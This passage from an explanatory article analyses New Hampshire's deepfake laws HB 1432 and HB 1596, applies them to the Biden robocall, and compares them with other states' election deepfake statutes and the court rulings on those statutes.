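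After the ruling, Frese's lawyers asked the Supreme Court, in the ACLU's *Frese v. Formella Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, whether the First Amendment allows any criminal prosecution for allegedly defaming a public official. If the Court ever held that it does not, prosecutions over deepfakes of police officers and politicians would be in serious doubt.

### Other uses of the law

Cole's case appears to be the only prosecution under RSA 638:26-a so far. It is unclear whether anyone has sued under RSA 507:8-j, the civil section. Skehan could sue despite the acquittal, since Cole allegedly made the video himself. But Skehan would have to overcome the parody exemption and prove that the video caused him a loss. That would be difficult because the video only showed an officer being too friendly.

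Victims of more serious abuse may do better with older laws. In *S.D. v. N.B.* (2023), the New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled that computer-generated images can constitute harassment. According to the Concord Monitor's *Deepfake computer images can constitute harassment says NH Supreme Court* (2023), the offender had posted fantasies about the victim being raped or shot, put a profile of her on a dating app, and made fake images of her naked and stabbed. Advocates said the decision showed victims they could go to court to stop such behaviour. For such victims, a court order may be more useful than damages under RSA 507:8-j.

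## New Hampshire's separate election law and those of other states

New Hampshire regulates deepfakes in elections through HB 1596, which requires them to carry a disclosure. Sununu signed it on 2 August 2024, two weeks after HB 1432, and the governor's office lists it in *Governor Chris Sununu Signs 45 Bills Into Law, Vetoes 3* (2024). It became RSA 664:14-c, the number HB 1432 had first proposed for its own ban on election deepfakes.

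HB 1596 also predates the robocall, although it is often seen as the state's response to it. AGORA's *New Hampshire HB 1596 (AI Usage in Political Advertising)* dates the proposal to 3 January 2024. The House passed it in March without debate, according to NHPR's *New Hampshire lawmakers take on AI in political ads*.

### What HB 1596 requires

The law forbids people and organisations from distributing an AI-made deepfake of a candidate, election official or party within 90 days of an election unless it carries a set disclosure. The final text, in the New Hampshire General Court's *Requiring a disclosure of deceptive artificial intelligence usage in political advertising* (2024), applies to any "message", so it covers deepfakes that are not paid advertisements or do not mention the election. It also covers deepfakes that are not hostile, such as a fake video of a candidate rescuing a dog.

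The 90-day windows together cover more than half of an even-numbered year. The New Hampshire General Court's *Political Expenditures and Contributions*, the chapter of the code that contains HB 1596, extends these rules to presidential primaries and to city, town and school district elections. New Hampshire holds many town elections in March, a state primary in September and a general election in November.

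Under HB 1596, a distributor breaks the law if they knew or "should have known" that the message was a deepfake, a much lower standard than the one in HB 1432. A voter who carelessly shares a suspicious clip in October could be liable without knowing it was fake or wishing anyone harm. But HB 1596 covers only messages made with AI, so it excludes a photograph altered by hand. Sandle's worry about proving that AI made something is therefore a problem for HB 1596, though it mostly does not apply to HB 1432.

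The disclosure must tell people that AI produced or manipulated the material and that the events in it "did not occur". In a video, it must stay on screen the whole time and be at least as large as the largest other text. In an audio recording, it must be spoken at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than that.

HB 1596 does not require a label on parody, and its exemptions for online services, news reports, paid election communications, and satire or impersonation closely follow those in HB 1432. It also exempts individuals who had no reasonable way of knowing that they were distributing a deepfake.

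A candidate or election official shown in an unlawful deepfake can ask a court to stop its publication and can sue the sponsor for damages. The court may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. Anyone else has to go through the state. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *664:18 Complaints*, any candidate or voter can complain to the attorney general, who can prosecute the violator or order them to stop. HB 1596 sets no penalty of its own, so the chapter's general rule in the New Hampshire General Court's *664:21 Penalty* applies. A violation is a misdemeanour for an individual and a felony for any other "person", such as a company or political committee.

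| | HB 1432 | HB 1596 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Creating, distributing or presenting a deepfake in order to harm the person depicted | Distributing an AI-made deepfake of a candidate, election official or party |
| Timing | Any time | Within 90 days of an election |
| Knowledge | Acted knowingly | Knew or should have known |
| Effect of a label | No exemption | Makes distribution lawful under this act |
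| Who enforces | Prosecutors; the person depicted can sue the creator | Attorney general; the candidate or official depicted can sue the sponsor |
| Penalty | Class B felony | Misdemeanour for an individual, felony for an organisation |

Labeling an attack advertisement as HB 1596 requires may not protect a campaign from prosecution under HB 1432. Suppose a campaign makes a labeled deepfake of its opponent taking a bribe. It has complied with the election law, but it has still knowingly made a deepfake of an identifiable person, and attack advertisements are meant to damage the opponent's reputation. Unless the advertisement counts as parody, it could be a felony under HB 1432. The legislature deleted the election ban from HB 1432, but the remaining crime could have the same effect on hostile deepfakes, and it applies all year.

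### The robocall under HB 1596

An identical robocall today would probably violate HB 1596, because the call went out two days before a primary and carried no disclosure. Kramer's purpose, which would be the main difficulty under HB 1432, would not matter. He knew the voice was fake because he had ordered it himself. His argument that the primary was a straw poll would also be weaker. The judge had let him make it largely because it was relevant to his intent, and the chapter expressly covers presidential primaries.

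The defence's best argument is that Biden was not on the printed ballot. The chapter's definition of a candidate does not require a printed name. Under the wording in force since January 2025, anyone who has raised or spent money to win a nomination or office is a candidate, and Biden was raising money for re-election. But HB 1596 covers a deepfake of "a candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot". If "on the state or local ballot" applies to candidates, a write-in candidate is arguably not covered.

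The phrase is better read as applying only to parties. It directly follows "party", and it makes no sense for election officials, who don't have to be on a ballot to do their jobs. The other reading would also leave write-in candidates unprotected for no obvious reason. Still, a defence lawyer could use the ambiguity, which a few extra words in the bill would have removed. The 90-day window avoids this problem because it depends on whether any candidate will appear on the ballot, and other Democrats did.

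HB 1596 also supports reading "digitally altered" in HB 1432 to include a voice generated from a script. The two acts define a deepfake identically, and the label that HB 1596 requires describes a deepfake as "manipulated or generated" by AI. The phrase "created or intentionally manipulated" is less relevant because it belongs to HB 1596's definition of "synthetic media", a term that the act's rules, which apply to deepfakes, never use. But the label's wording shows that the legislature evidently thought a generated recording could be a deepfake, and a court would have good reason to read the identical definition in HB 1432, from the same session, the same way.

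Oddly, under these penalties Kramer, who planned the call, would face a misdemeanour, while Voice Broadcasting, the company that dialled for him, could face a felony if it should have known the voice was fake. The exemption for paid messages would not obviously protect the company, because it covers broadcasters, publishers and websites but not robocall companies.

Under HB 1596, Biden could sue Kramer as the sponsor, but the voters who received the call could not. They could instead use two older sections of the same chapter, which forbid false caller ID and require prerecorded political messages to name who paid for them. Both sections let injured people sue for at least $1,000.

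There appears to be no report of anyone using HB 1596 in the 2026 campaign. According to NHPR's *NH Attorney General orders firms to stop anonymous political mailers* (2026), the attorney general did act against three mailers in that year's US Senate race, but because they did not identify who had paid for them.

### Laws in other states

By June 2026, 31 states had passed laws on election deepfakes, most of them in 2024 or later, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Curi and Deehan (2026), in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, use the same data but put the number in effect at 29, because courts had struck down laws in California and Hawaii.

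Most of these laws, like HB 1596, allow a deepfake if it carries a label. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, says in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) that 28 of the 31 states require disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even with a warning. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* adds Oregon to the states with bans. A 90-day window is the most common time limit.

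Texas passed one of the first election deepfake laws in 2019. It makes it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Unlike HB 1432, it covers only elections and only video, so it would not cover a robocall. Minnesota's 2023 criminal law covers audio as well. It also punishes people who spread a deepfake to influence an election even if they don't mean to harm the person depicted, whereas HB 1432 requires intent to harm.

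California went furthest in regulating platforms. Its 2024 law AB 2655 required large social networks to block or label deceptive election deepfakes, a duty HB 1432 does not place on online services. Another 2024 law, AB 2839, banned many such deepfakes. A third, AB 2355, requires disclaimers on AI-generated political advertisements, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, a list of state laws.

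Vermont's Act 75 of 2026 responds more directly to the New Hampshire robocall, which prompted the proposal, according to VTDigger's *Content creator ‘Planet Hank’ sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe*. Within 90 days of an election, the act requires a disclosure on realistic fakes that injure a candidate's reputation or give voters materially false information (Vermont General Assembly, *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections*, 2026). HB 1432 also covers reputational harm, but it doesn't require the fake to be realistic, and it punishes violators with prison, while Vermont fines them.

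Maryland and Louisiana also passed laws in 2026. Maryland's ban applies all year and carries up to five years in prison, compared with up to seven under HB 1432. Louisiana requires campaign calls that use AI to reproduce a public figure's voice to disclose this at the beginning, a rule that would closely fit the Biden call. The fine for a first violation is up to $2,500.

### How courts have treated them

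Challengers have won most of the recent cases, usually under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction blocking much of AB 2839 while the case continued. He found that the law was probably too broad and restricted protected political speech, including satire. In August 2025 he ruled against the law in a case brought by the satirical website the Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble, writing that the state could not "preemptively sterilize political content" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). That month he also rejected AB 2655, but on the ground that Section 230 overrode it.

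The Babylon Bee won again in January 2026, this time in Hawaii. Hawaii's law covered advertisements that recklessly risked harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or changing how people voted, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The challengers' lawyers said that legislators had rejected requests to exempt parody and satire. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, attributes the defeats in both states to the lack of satire exemptions. That explanation is too simple for California, because AB 2839 allowed satire if it was labeled.

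Minnesota's law has fared better so far, though no court has upheld it. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, asked a federal judge to block it. She refused in January 2025 because Kohls lacked standing, since the law did not seem to cover his parodies, and Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. The judge did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. X also challenged the law that April, but it was still in effect as of June 2026, according to NCSL data. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had argued after the first California ruling that the Minnesota and Texas bans were on "shaky legal ground".

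Two disputes in 2026 involved milder laws. In Vermont, Attorney General Charity Clark investigated an AI video of Representative Becca Balint by Poitras, a content creator known as Planet Hank. Her office indicated that it would probably drop the matter if he added the disclosure, according to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. He sued instead, arguing that the video was exempt. A judge then blocked the investigation, according to *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall.

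Montana's 2025 law applies only in the 60 days before an election and only to AI content meant to deceive voters, according to KTVH's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) notes that the law allows negative AI advertisements with a disclaimer. Judge Susan Watters still blocked the state from enforcing it against Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates. She considered their fear of enforcement legitimate because of how the state had handled complaints during the primary, Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

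The states' strongest argument is that a deepfake released hours before an election could mislead voters before anyone can debunk it. Public Citizen, which campaigns for these laws, gives this warning in its *Tracker*. The usual remedy for false speech is more speech, but that does little good after the polls close. The Biden call shows that the concern is realistic.

Supporters of disclosure laws add that a label leaves the speaker free to publish. Angela Brennan, the Democratic state representative who introduced HB 1596, said in NHPR's *New Hampshire law requires more transparency in AI-generated political ads* that the law did not limit the creator's speech and only meant that "a voter needs to be informed that this is not real".

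Challengers reply that requiring a label is itself a burden, especially on jokes. Evidence on whether labels work is mixed. Langehennig describes a 2025 study of 7,579 Americans in which labels on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the images' claims. Labels that only identified the images as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share them.

### What the rulings mean for New Hampshire

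HB 1596 is more vulnerable to legal challenge than New Hampshire's other deepfake law. Its satire exemption requires no label, which avoids one of the main problems with California's and Hawaii's laws. But it applies to people who should have known that something was fake, while Hawaii's law required recklessness. It also covers harmless and flattering deepfakes, and it applies for a longer period before an election than Montana's law.

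The size of the label is another weakness. HB 1596 requires 20 words in type that matches the largest text. California's AB 2839 had the same size rule, and the judge there objected in 2024 that the label could fill the whole screen. A court could reject this rule and still accept a smaller label, so HB 1596 might survive in part.

The objection to compulsory labels does not apply to HB 1432, which doesn't require one. The Section 230 ruling has little relevance because HB 1432 exempts online services from liability for other people's content. HB 1432 also exempts satire and requires a purpose of harming the person depicted, so it covers a much narrower range of innocent speech than the laws in California and Hawaii did.

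The free-speech objection to banning political deepfakes applies at least in part to HB 1432. The law punishes an attack advertisement whether or not it is labelled. Its requirement of a harmful purpose is a weak safeguard for political speech, because people are entitled to try to ruin a political opponent's reputation. *Frese v. Formella* would give the state little support if the advertisement was labelled.

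The satire exemption may not help people early enough. Poitras got a court order before he had to label his video. Cole, whose lawyer also called his video parody, was acquitted of felony charges about a year after his indictment. A political satirist in New Hampshire might reasonably decide not to take that risk.

None of these rulings binds New Hampshire courts, and no appeals court there has considered either act. If a challenge to HB 1432 succeeds, the most likely result is probably an order like Montana's, which protects particular speakers and leaves the law in force for everyone else. HB 1432's severability clause would make that easier.

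### Federal law

No federal law appears to have displaced these state laws by December 2026. Wiley reported in a June alert that federal law did not yet regulate deepfake political advertisements, and Curi and Deehan found in August that Congress still had not set a baseline. The Take It Down Act, the first federal deepfake law, covers intimate images published without consent. It overlaps with HB 1432 when someone makes a sexual deepfake to humiliate a victim, but it does not regulate election messages.

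President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so HB 1432 and HB 1596 remain in force unless Congress overrides them, a court blocks them or New Hampshire changes them.
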